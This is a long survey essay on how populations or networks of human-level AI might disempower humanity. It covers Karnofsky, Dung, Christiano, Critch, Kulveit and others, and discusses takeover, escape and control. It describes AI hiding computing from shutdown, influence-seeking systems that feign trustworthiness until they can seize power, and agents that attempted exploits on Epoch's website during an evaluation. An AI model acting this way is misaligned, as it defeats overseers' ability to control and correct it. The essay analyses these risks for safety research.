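We would, and the comparison does show that a population without bodies could do serious harm. But people on another planet would have their own food and electricity, whereas AI systems would depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. The lack of bodies is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a takeover than to a mass-casualty attack, and it will shrink as people build more robots and let AI control them. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts but acknowledge that how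 AI can act on the physical world will matter greatly.

Because the AI systems would depend on human hardware, turning it off also seems like an easy defence. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, and that people could greatly reduce the AI population by shutting down the few sites that hold most of the servers. But he expects that a large population of AI systems could secure some computing power beyond people's reach, with human help or by hiding what it was doing.

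A population of the size he has in mind would have difficulty hiding. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 300 million copies would need about 260 times the computing that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using to run its models in late 2025. A secret site with as much computing as that estimate for OpenAI could run only about a million copies. More efficient software would raise that number, but a hidden group would probably start out far smaller than the population the argument depends on.

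Karnofsky's better reply is that the systems might not need to hide. He expects people to run huge numbers of them because they are profitable, and to give them work throughout the economy, perhaps including control of robots and weapons. The systems could behave well for years. By then, switching them all off would stop much of the economy, and governments would hesitate to do that on ambiguous evidence, so people might not switch them off in time even though they still could.

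Karnofsky thinks running only a few copies would not solve the problem either. If plenty of computing power were available and only a little of it ran human-level AI, a single system that escaped control could multiply, with few other AI systems competing for the hardware. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If he is right, a limit on the number of copies has to cover the chips as well, as Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal does.

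Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, including scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble, but doubts that they would be enough. He compares this to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. He predicts that a few incidents would not make the world stop using AI, and so far they haven't. In one such incident, reported by Epoch AI, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's own website during an outside evaluation.

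Still, a conspiracy of human-level systems should be easier to detect than a superintelligence's plan. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, there would be about 300 leaks a year. That assumes the copies behave independently, and copies of one model may all keep the secret or all reveal it. But human-level systems will make mistakes as people do, and an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may act before it is ready. Early failures are therefore likely if such systems are hostile at all. Karnofsky gives a good reason to doubt that people would respond to them, but he doesn't show that they couldn't.

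### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung has put similar ideas into a formal argument. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, concludes that by 2100 AI will have permanently taken away humanity's ability to determine its own future, most likely by causing extinction. He reaches this in five steps:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
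2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, at least some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it does not try to do what its designers want.
4. If so, some of this misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The conclusion follows if all five steps are true. The fifth adds very little, because by Dung's definition an AI capable of disempowering humanity succeeds whenever it tries. Most of the dispute about ability therefore concerns the first step.

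Dung suggests reading the argument in terms of probability. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion at least a 41% chance. Lowering the first step to 10% reduces that minimum to about 5%. These are minimums because humanity might lose control in other ways, for example if someone deliberately built an AI to attack people.

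Like Karnofsky, Dung thinks that superintelligence is unnecessary, partly because a developer with enough computing to train a powerful system could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies. But his threshold is higher than Karnofsky's, because he has in mind AI that is better than people in some areas that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. His main evidence is that humans came to dominate other mammals because of their superior minds. If Henrich is right that shared knowledge explains much of that dominance, this evidence is weaker. Even if Dung is right, his argument shows only that an AI short of superintelligence could win, not that AI systems merely equal to people could.

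In the EA Forum discussion of Dung's paper, one critic complained that "disempowerment" covers very different futures. People might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live well, or AI systems might keep them poor and oppressed. Dung replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction.

The critic also argued, in line with Bostrom's point about relative power, that taking over the world becomes harder as technology advances, because by the time small groups can build very capable AI, many capable AI systems will already exist, and many of them will have an interest in preventing a takeover. Dung agreed this was a good point but replied that every later system would then have to be safe or be stopped by the existing ones, which did not seem very safe to him. The point matters most for Karnofsky's argument when a single developer is far ahead. The first large population of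 human-level AI would face little opposition from other AI systems, but later ones would face a lot.

Another exchange concerned whether AI systems would fight at all. The critic cited Fearon's argument for settlements, and another participant replied that misjudged strength could still cause a war. For example, if the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and people think they have a 50% chance, each may demand more than the other will give up. The critic accepted that such a war was possible, but not that it was the most likely outcome.

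The critic's objection about unity is the most serious for Karnofsky. A set of people who together control more than 99% of the world's wealth could take over the world if they all decided to, but they don't, largely because they are not a coordinated group. Karnofsky's claim that very few things could end civilisation if they tried therefore seems wrong, since many large groups could if all their members tried at once. Dung replied that a unified, powerful agent with no concern for people would plausibly try to take control, but conceded that the outcome is hard to predict if the AI systems are not unified or not completely misaligned. Copies of one model might unite more easily than the world's richest people, since they have the same training and start with much the same dispositions. But Karnofsky's arithmetic gives only the number of copies, and the case for a takeover also needs a reason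 to think that they would act together.

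## The view that catastrophe does not require an AI able to defeat everyone

Karnofsky's scenario depends on a huge number of AI systems acting together against people. Other researchers describe catastrophes that require neither this coordination nor a system smarter than a person. A single system of limited ability might control something important, such as a power grid, and do great harm before anyone could stop it. Or people might hand over more and more work and authority to AI systems until they could no longer take it back.

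### Harm through access

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible uses of AI, points out that AI agents act directly on the world. A fault in an agent that coordinates a supply chain can therefore cause financial losses, safety risks or the breakdown of critical processes. The severity of the harm depends mainly on what the agent controls.

Ordinary software provides examples. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on a faulty program that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In such cases, roughly:

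harm ≈ damage per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping its trading program after one minute would have saved nearly all the money. The damage per minute depends on how much the system controls, how fast it acts and how many copies are running. Intelligence matters mostly for how long the damage continues, because a clever system might hide the damage or resist being switched off, but a system that does its damage within minutes doesn't need to resist.

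A system that controls weapons also doesn't need to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If Soviet engineers had connected the system directly to the launch controls, it could have started a nuclear war without being any more intelligent than it was.

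Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many copies of one model are in use, one unusual input can make them all fail at once. The copies don't have to conspire for this to happen, and it looks like success to the people in charge because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion. Suppose ten AI systems check a decision and each misses one fault in ten. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss the same fault only once in ten billion cases, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, they will all miss it once in ten.

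People can prevent much of this harm by controlling access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend several established methods in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Under the principle of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit. Regulators introduced new ones for share trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices.

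These methods work only if people apply them correctly, and in 2026 a misconfigured internet connection let AI models under test break into real companies' systems. But harm through access is more likely to be a mass-casualty event or an economic disaster than a takeover. Once the system stops, people are still in charge and can rebuild.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh calls a risk accumulative when many AI systems each disrupt only part of society, and the disruptions become dangerous as they make one another worse. When harm accumulates this way, there may be no single system to switch off. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, the risk of a single abrupt catastrophe that starts with one superintelligence whose influence reaches almost everything.

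Her main example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have destroyed trust in the news, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response and drift into war.

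One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains why a collapse might be worldwide, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, describes two ways people could lose control. Both assume that developers have not learned how to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want.

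Christiano's first scenario arises because some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but Bob can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to help people far more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure.

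Institutions would therefore use AI to pursue proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime. At first, the easiest way might be to prevent crime, but later it might be to discourage victims from complaining and hide the force's own failures. People could fix the measure for a while, but as the system became more complex, they would need AI to design the fixes, and that AI would also be pursuing a measurable target. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, so even experts might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

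In the second kind of failure, some AI systems want power, which the first kind does not require. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would score well in training, because a high score would get developers to use it. Training might therefore preserve such systems, and anyone who rewarded systems for seeming trustworthy would also reward influence-seekers that were good at appearing trustworthy.

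Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking AI systems would be. They might be common, because many different goals would give an AI reason to seek influence, and only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, and might teach it to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

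Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as it helped them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might disrupt many automated systems at once, and people might depend on them too heavily to recover. The systems would then gain more by seizing what they could than by cooperating. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. It could also happen without any visible disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

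A commenter on the post complained that readers had assumed the story involved no robot armies, although by then any army worth having would be robotic. The commenter is right, and this limits what the second story can prove, because by the end the AI systems together can defeat everyone. But they could not at the start, and much of their strength comes from positions that people gave them. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He thought it would then be too late to change course, because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workforce could stop them from trying.

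### Competing firms that no one steers

AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a disaster caused by competition rather than by any single person or AI. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray hurries to rejoin them, and it hardly matters who is leading. It might be easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop one person from going.

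Critch applies this to a scenario he calls the "production web". Companies adopt AI software that manages staff better than human managers, and those that don't adopt it lose business. Automated companies in construction, materials and manufacturing trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from companies run by people. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming anyone. By the time people realise the companies are using up farmland, water and air, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

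Critch tells three versions of the story. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the business. All three end the same way because competition rewards whichever companies automate fastest. If a regulator closed one of them, a rival would take its customers. Critch therefore wants less intense competition as well as AI systems that care about people.

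His argument is weakest on ownership. A company whose AI really served its shareholders would keep paying them, and would presumably warn them if they were about to run out of water. The blogger Scott Alexander raises a similar objection to his own story in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software, and eventually sells batteries only to other automated companies. People must have invested in the first company in any such chain, so he suggests they should always be the "stockholders of last resort".

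Alexander thinks things could still go wrong by accident if there were many layers of companies serving other companies. If each of a hundred layers preserved 99% of what the layer before it wanted, only about 37% of the original aim would survive. He also mentions two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who watched this happen in 2011, worked out that one seller set its price at about 1.27 times the other's and the other at 0.998 times the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%.

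Nobody had to buy the book, and the sellers could easily correct their prices. Owners can also correct an automated company as long as they keep checking it, but competition might lead them to stop checking. If meetings with human directors slowed a company down, the directors might tell its AI to consult them less often, even if every board would prefer that all the companies slow down together.

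### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general explanation of how people could lose influence. They argue that markets and states serve people partly because both depend on people. People earn money by working, and companies make what they want to buy. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

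If AI did this work, companies would have less reason to pay most people, and states would have less reason to keep them educated, prosperous or content. People could still vote, strike and choose what to buy, but strikes would achieve little and most people would have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people have little say over the economy or the state, though they may live comfortably, and absolute disempowerment if automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

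The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or other resources and can give less attention to its citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it struck oil in 1969, probably because its institutions were already strong. Pensioners are another partial exception, since they do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. These cases suggest that institutions can keep serving people they don't need. Neither is a full test, however, because Norway still needs Norwegian workers and most workers expect to become pensioners.

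Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing automated companies and sharing out the money, would make people even more dependent on the state. Citizens would rely on the government for their income instead of paying for it, which would give it more power over them and leave them less able to influence it.

### A food supply handed over firm by firm

An example helps show when people would lose the ability to go back. Suppose ten supermarket chains supply most of a country's food, and one starts using an AI agent that orders stock no better than a good human buyer but does it much faster and more cheaply.

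| Step | What changes | Who could still reverse it | What reversing it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent suggests orders, and a human buyer approves them | The buyer | Nothing |
| 2 | The agent places the orders itself, which cuts the chain's costs by 3% | The chain's managers | The 3% saving, and a few weeks' disruption |
| 3 | The other nine chains do the same so that they can match its prices | All ten chains together, or a regulator | Slightly dearer food, but a chain that acted alone might go out of business |
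| 4 | Wholesalers, hauliers and farms automate to keep up, and experienced staff leave | The government, with the industry's help | Years of retraining; switching off at once would empty the shelves |
| 5 | The automated companies trade mainly with one another, pay most of the country's taxes and run many of the government's own services | A government that would accept severe shortages and could act without those services | Possibly hunger and unrest |

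The agents are no more intelligent at the fifth step than at the first. The managers and ministers keep the same legal powers throughout, but using them becomes more expensive and requires more people to agree. Supermarkets often make a profit of only a few per cent, so after the third step a single chain could hardly afford to go back to running without agents. After the fourth, the whole country would struggle to go back. A regulator would do best to act between those two steps, perhaps by requiring every chain to keep enough trained buyers to run without its agents.

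Dependence alone isn't a catastrophe, since people already depend on electricity and mostly live better for it. A catastrophe would also require something like a fault in all the agents at once or the diversion of resources that Critch describes.

### Whether people would notice and resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technology has often provoked conflict. The paper cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. It adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Fear of AI could similarly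 produce bans or mass movements well before the worst harms arrived.

People would probably put up some resistance, but the objection is a little unfair to both works. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider at some length whether states could restrain markets. They doubt it because companies that profit from automation would use some of their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they would be poorly directed and that any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance could also make things worse, since a violent conflict over AI might be a shock that a weakened society could not survive.

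### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case that people will stay in control. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades and to depend on what people and institutions choose. They accept the premise of the argument about access, that power matters more than intelligence. They conclude that people should limit the power they give to AI systems, and they expect that people mostly will.

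One reason is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown a great deal since.

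Organisations adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had let it use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures teach organisations to give an AI important work only after it has succeeded at less important work. They acknowledge that an AI waiting for more power before misbehaving would also succeed at the less important work, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

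They also argue that careless companies tend to lose. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety record and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out differently. Its harms were hard to trace to any one product, and regulators were slow to act. A gradual loss of control would resemble the harms of social media much more than a car crash, so Waymo's success offers little reassurance about it.

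Narayanan and Kapoor consider accumulating harms, such as growing inequality and the decline of democracy, extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. These harms come from people who use AI for their own ends, and some don't require goal-directed AI. For example, an employer can use a simple scoring program to mistreat workers, and limiting how capable AI may become would not prevent that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly concludes that much of the work of preventing or containing a gradual loss of control would have to happen after developers release their systems, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

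Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI. This is a significant gap, because access to weapons is one of the clearest ways a system of ordinary ability could cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that readers who came round to the idea because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on any one model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan concludes of preparations for catastrophic risk: "We have work to do but we're on track." Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay of theirs, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

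AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) concedes that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but considers this the wrong question. It names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Slow adoption would be little protection against a biological attack, since one success could kill a great many people even if most companies had barely begun to use AI.

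### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* counts both among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if it never becomes superhumanly persuasive.

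Narayanan and Kapoor's work on reliability has held up better. In a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser, they tried to measure the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. They want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In August 2026, they also presented early evidence from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

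These findings give companies good reason to adopt agents slowly, which makes a rapid handover of the economy less likely. But if competition pushes companies to give agents broad access anyway, unreliable agents would be more dangerous than reliable ones, so the findings are no reason to expect less harm from that access.

There is much less evidence about accumulating harm. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create, but they report no results. In their simplified model, wages rise while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every job, so rising wages would be consistent with either view. A more direct test would be to ask companies and government agencies to work without their AI systems for a few days each year, and to record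 whether they take longer to recover each time.

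## The view that many coordinated minds can amount to a superintelligence

Karnofsky treats copies of an AI as a workforce and asks whether there would be enough of them to defeat humanity. Other researchers go further and claim that a large, well-organised group could itself be a superintelligence, able to solve problems far beyond any of its members. If so, superintelligence could emerge without anyone building a single mind more intelligent than a human.

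### More members or better organisation

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's two ways to improve a collective as adding more minds or organising them better. More minds help with work that can be done in parallel. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of a large accounting firm, which can get through far more accounts than one accountant.

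Better organisation can make a group more capable without adding members. *SRG 4*, from the same reading guide, lists better communication, well-designed incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better pooling of information as ways to do this. Prediction markets, for example, pool information by letting people bet on an event, so the price reflects what all the traders know.

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter PhilGoetz argued that organisation matters much more than numbers. Using four lists of important advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed this on science's limited capacity to recognise and spread good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries, and his figures fit both explanations. But if he is even partly right, reorganising existing scientists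 could achieve a lot.

In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) extended Bostrom's idea to copies of an AI. He expects developers to copy any human-level AI many times to get more work from it, and to let the copies share what they learn. He calls the result a "collective AGI". Like Henrich, he attributes people's dominance over chimpanzees to shared culture.

Ngo accepts that a group is less efficient than a single mind of the same size. The parts of a brain develop together and fit together well, so he thinks someone with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a group is more flexible, since its members can change how they divide work or settle disagreements, while a brain can't easily redesign itself. One commenter doubted that this contrast would hold for AI, because engineers might find it easy to change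 an AI's internal structure too.

### Superhuman ability spread over many services

The engineer Eric Drexler had already proposed a different kind of collective in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls it "Comprehensive AI Services", a large set of AI systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating text or recognising speech, with some systems coordinating others.

No single service needs to be generally intelligent, because developing new services is itself a service. Suppose a hospital needs software to plan its operating theatres and none exists. AI systems could interpret the request, ask questions, suggest a design, build and test the software, and improve it using the staff's feedback. The whole system can therefore gain almost any ability people ask for. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from the same year, Drexler remarks that "comprehensive"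 serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would only receive a text, return a translation and stop. Training it to be fast and accurate would encourage it to use its knowledge only for translating. Drexler concludes that a system can have extensive knowledge of the world without having plans for it, and so without having a reason to gain resources or avoid shutdown.

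On this view, goal-directed agents are optional. Drexler expects little demand for an all-purpose agent that improves itself, since a set of services could do the same work. He acknowledges that the services could still help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study when a system of services might start to behave like an agent.

The leading language models are much more general than Drexler's services, although companies do sell AI as a service and build products that combine several systems. The same model can translate a contract, explain it and write software to manage it, and developers sell these models as agents because customers want to hand over whole jobs. Today's systems therefore look more like the members of Ngo's collective, each of which is generally capable, can take on many roles and might have ambitious goals of its own.

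### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents when no single agent has it. This patchwork AGI hypothesis concerns human-level generality, a much lower bar than superintelligence, but the same process could continue beyond that level.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and A combines everything into a summary. Together, the agents can do financial analysis that none of them could do alone.

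The example explains delegation well, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis. One general-purpose model can now do all four jobs if it has a search tool, a document reader and somewhere to run code. A, B, C and D mainly lack one another's tools. Supporting the hypothesis requires cases in which the agents have different abilities that nobody could easily combine in one model.

Tomašev and colleagues think cost will lead to such specialists. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a leading model costs $1 a task, a specialist costs 5 cents, and the specialist can handle 90% of the tasks. Sending only the remaining 10% to the leading model cuts the average cost to about 15 cents. Developers also adapt agents to particular fields by giving them special tools and procedures, which can make them worse at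 other work.

There is a mathematical argument for specialists too. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare one model that learns every task with a set of specialists and a router that sends each problem to the right one. They start from a standard result about how slowly errors shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows:

error of one general model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of K specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

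D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem, roughly the number of things that can vary independently, and d is the number for the hardest specialist task. Halving the error takes 2^D times as many examples for the general model and 2^d times as many for the specialists. If D is 20 and d is 5, the general model needs about a million times as many examples, while the specialists need 32 times as many.

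These formulas assume that the router never makes a mistake and that the general model can't learn that the tasks are separate. Real networks can learn to treat different tasks differently, and models with the popular "mixture of experts" design have an internal router. The argument gives a good reason to divide up difficult problems, but engineers can often do that inside one model.

A patchwork also needs its agents to find and understand one another. Companies have developed shared protocols for this, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than people can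 build safeguards for it.

The agents might also become much more capable as a group without changing individually. For example, a new orchestrator, the program that assigns their tasks, might match tasks to agents better. Some networks might not need an orchestrator, because agents could buy one another's help.

It could be hard to tell when a network of agents had become a superintelligence, since there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking whether the network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best teams can do and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for "intelligence cores", which are stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

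A thousand agents can form about 41 billion groups of four, so nobody could test every possible team. Monitors would have to concentrate on teams that people actually use, and might miss an unusual combination until it did something surprising. Teams' abilities may also grow gradually, in which case tracking that growth would tell monitors more than checking for any single threshold.

### Organisations and markets of AI

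Genewein and colleagues start with agents that are already at human level, which is where the patchwork hypothesis ends. They describe groups of such agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself. A group might be a centralised organisation, such as a fully automated company, or a market in which agents trade.

A centralised group of AI copies would avoid many of the difficulties of employing people.

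| Task | With human staff | With copies of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a skilled worker | Years of education and training | Copy one that already has the skill |
| Spreading a lesson | Teach each person | Share the full record, or combine what the copies' networks have learned |
| Reporting to the top | Pass summaries through layers of managers | Send reports directly to a coordinating AI |
| Cutting staff | Lose their knowledge and experience | Pause the copies and restart them later |

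A company could add AI researchers much faster than human ones. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Expanding the profession that much took decades. A company with AI researchers might run 20 times as many within hours by pausing other work, or within weeks by installing more chips.

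Better communication could also change how large organisations work. If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with a million workers needs five layers of managers between them and the chief executive, and information can get lost at every layer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. It might still need help, because one 500-token report a day from each of a million agents comes to 500 million tokens, far more than today's leading models can take in at once.

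In the market version, agents bid for work without a central planner. Prices direct each task to whoever can do it most cheaply, and the market as a whole solves problems that no participant fully understands. Human markets already do this, but AI agents could trade much faster. Genewein and colleagues expect both kinds of group to exist, and think the useful question is where each will arise.

Proponents of this view are unsure how much smarter a group of near-identical copies would be than one copy. Human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from their members' different expertise. In today's AI teams, the "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from parallel work. Developers could give the copies different expertise by training one as a chemist and another as a lawyer, then making thousands of each.

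Specialisation might also build on itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. A society that divides its work saves resources. It can use them to support more members and narrower specialisms, which save still more resources. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this would be a major or a minor source of progress for AI.

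### Whether intelligence has always been social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) goes further and argues that the idea of superintelligence as one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could record grain deliveries without knowing how the whole economy depended on his accounts.

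They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and they expect intelligence to grow "like a city". An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine their answers. Any copy that got stuck could do the same.

History supports the claim that social organisation can greatly increase what minds achieve, but it is much weaker evidence that AI must develop in the same way. Human brains hardly changed, so organisation and culture were almost the only things that could improve. AI developers can build bigger minds as well as improve how they are organised.

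Evans and colleagues also argue that even a single AI model reasons like a group. They rely on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another AI looked for signs of conversation in their written reasoning, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective, disagreeing and reconciling views. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. These comparisons adjust for R1's longer reasoning. R1 also showed more of this behaviour on harder problems.

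To find out whether the conversation helped, the researchers altered a smaller model's internal activity as it worked. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into thousands of features, and found one feature that was active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

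In a third experiment, the researchers trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and the model began to question and contradict itself without being rewarded for it. Before this training, the researchers also taught some models to imitate dialogues and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems. After 40 training steps, the dialogue version of one model got 38% right and the single-voice version 28%. For another model, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

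These are good reasons to think that questioning and disagreement help a model reason, but Evans and colleagues overstate the result when they say that conversation causally accounts for the advantage of leading reasoning models. The experiments that changed the models' behaviour used small models, mostly on one kind of arithmetic puzzle. The surprise feature was also unusually effective. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. Perhaps surprise mainly makes a model stop and check its work, as a person working alone might.

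Kim and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind imagining one. Either way, all the voices come from the same network. The experiments therefore show that one mind can benefit from reasoning like a group, but they don't measure how much a million separate minds would gain from working together.

### Groups of people, and people with AI

Psychologists have looked for something like general intelligence in human groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. A group's general performance depended only weakly on how intelligent its members were, and more on how well they read other people's feelings and how evenly they shared the talking. In *Smart groups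 of smart people*, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found instead that the members' intelligence explained most of the difference between groups. If they are right, better organisation would improve a group's performance less than Bostrom's list suggests.

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, has tried to improve much larger groups. His software divides people into small chat rooms, each with an AI agent that passes the room's main arguments to other rooms. This lets everyone take part in a manageable conversation while good ideas spread through the whole group.

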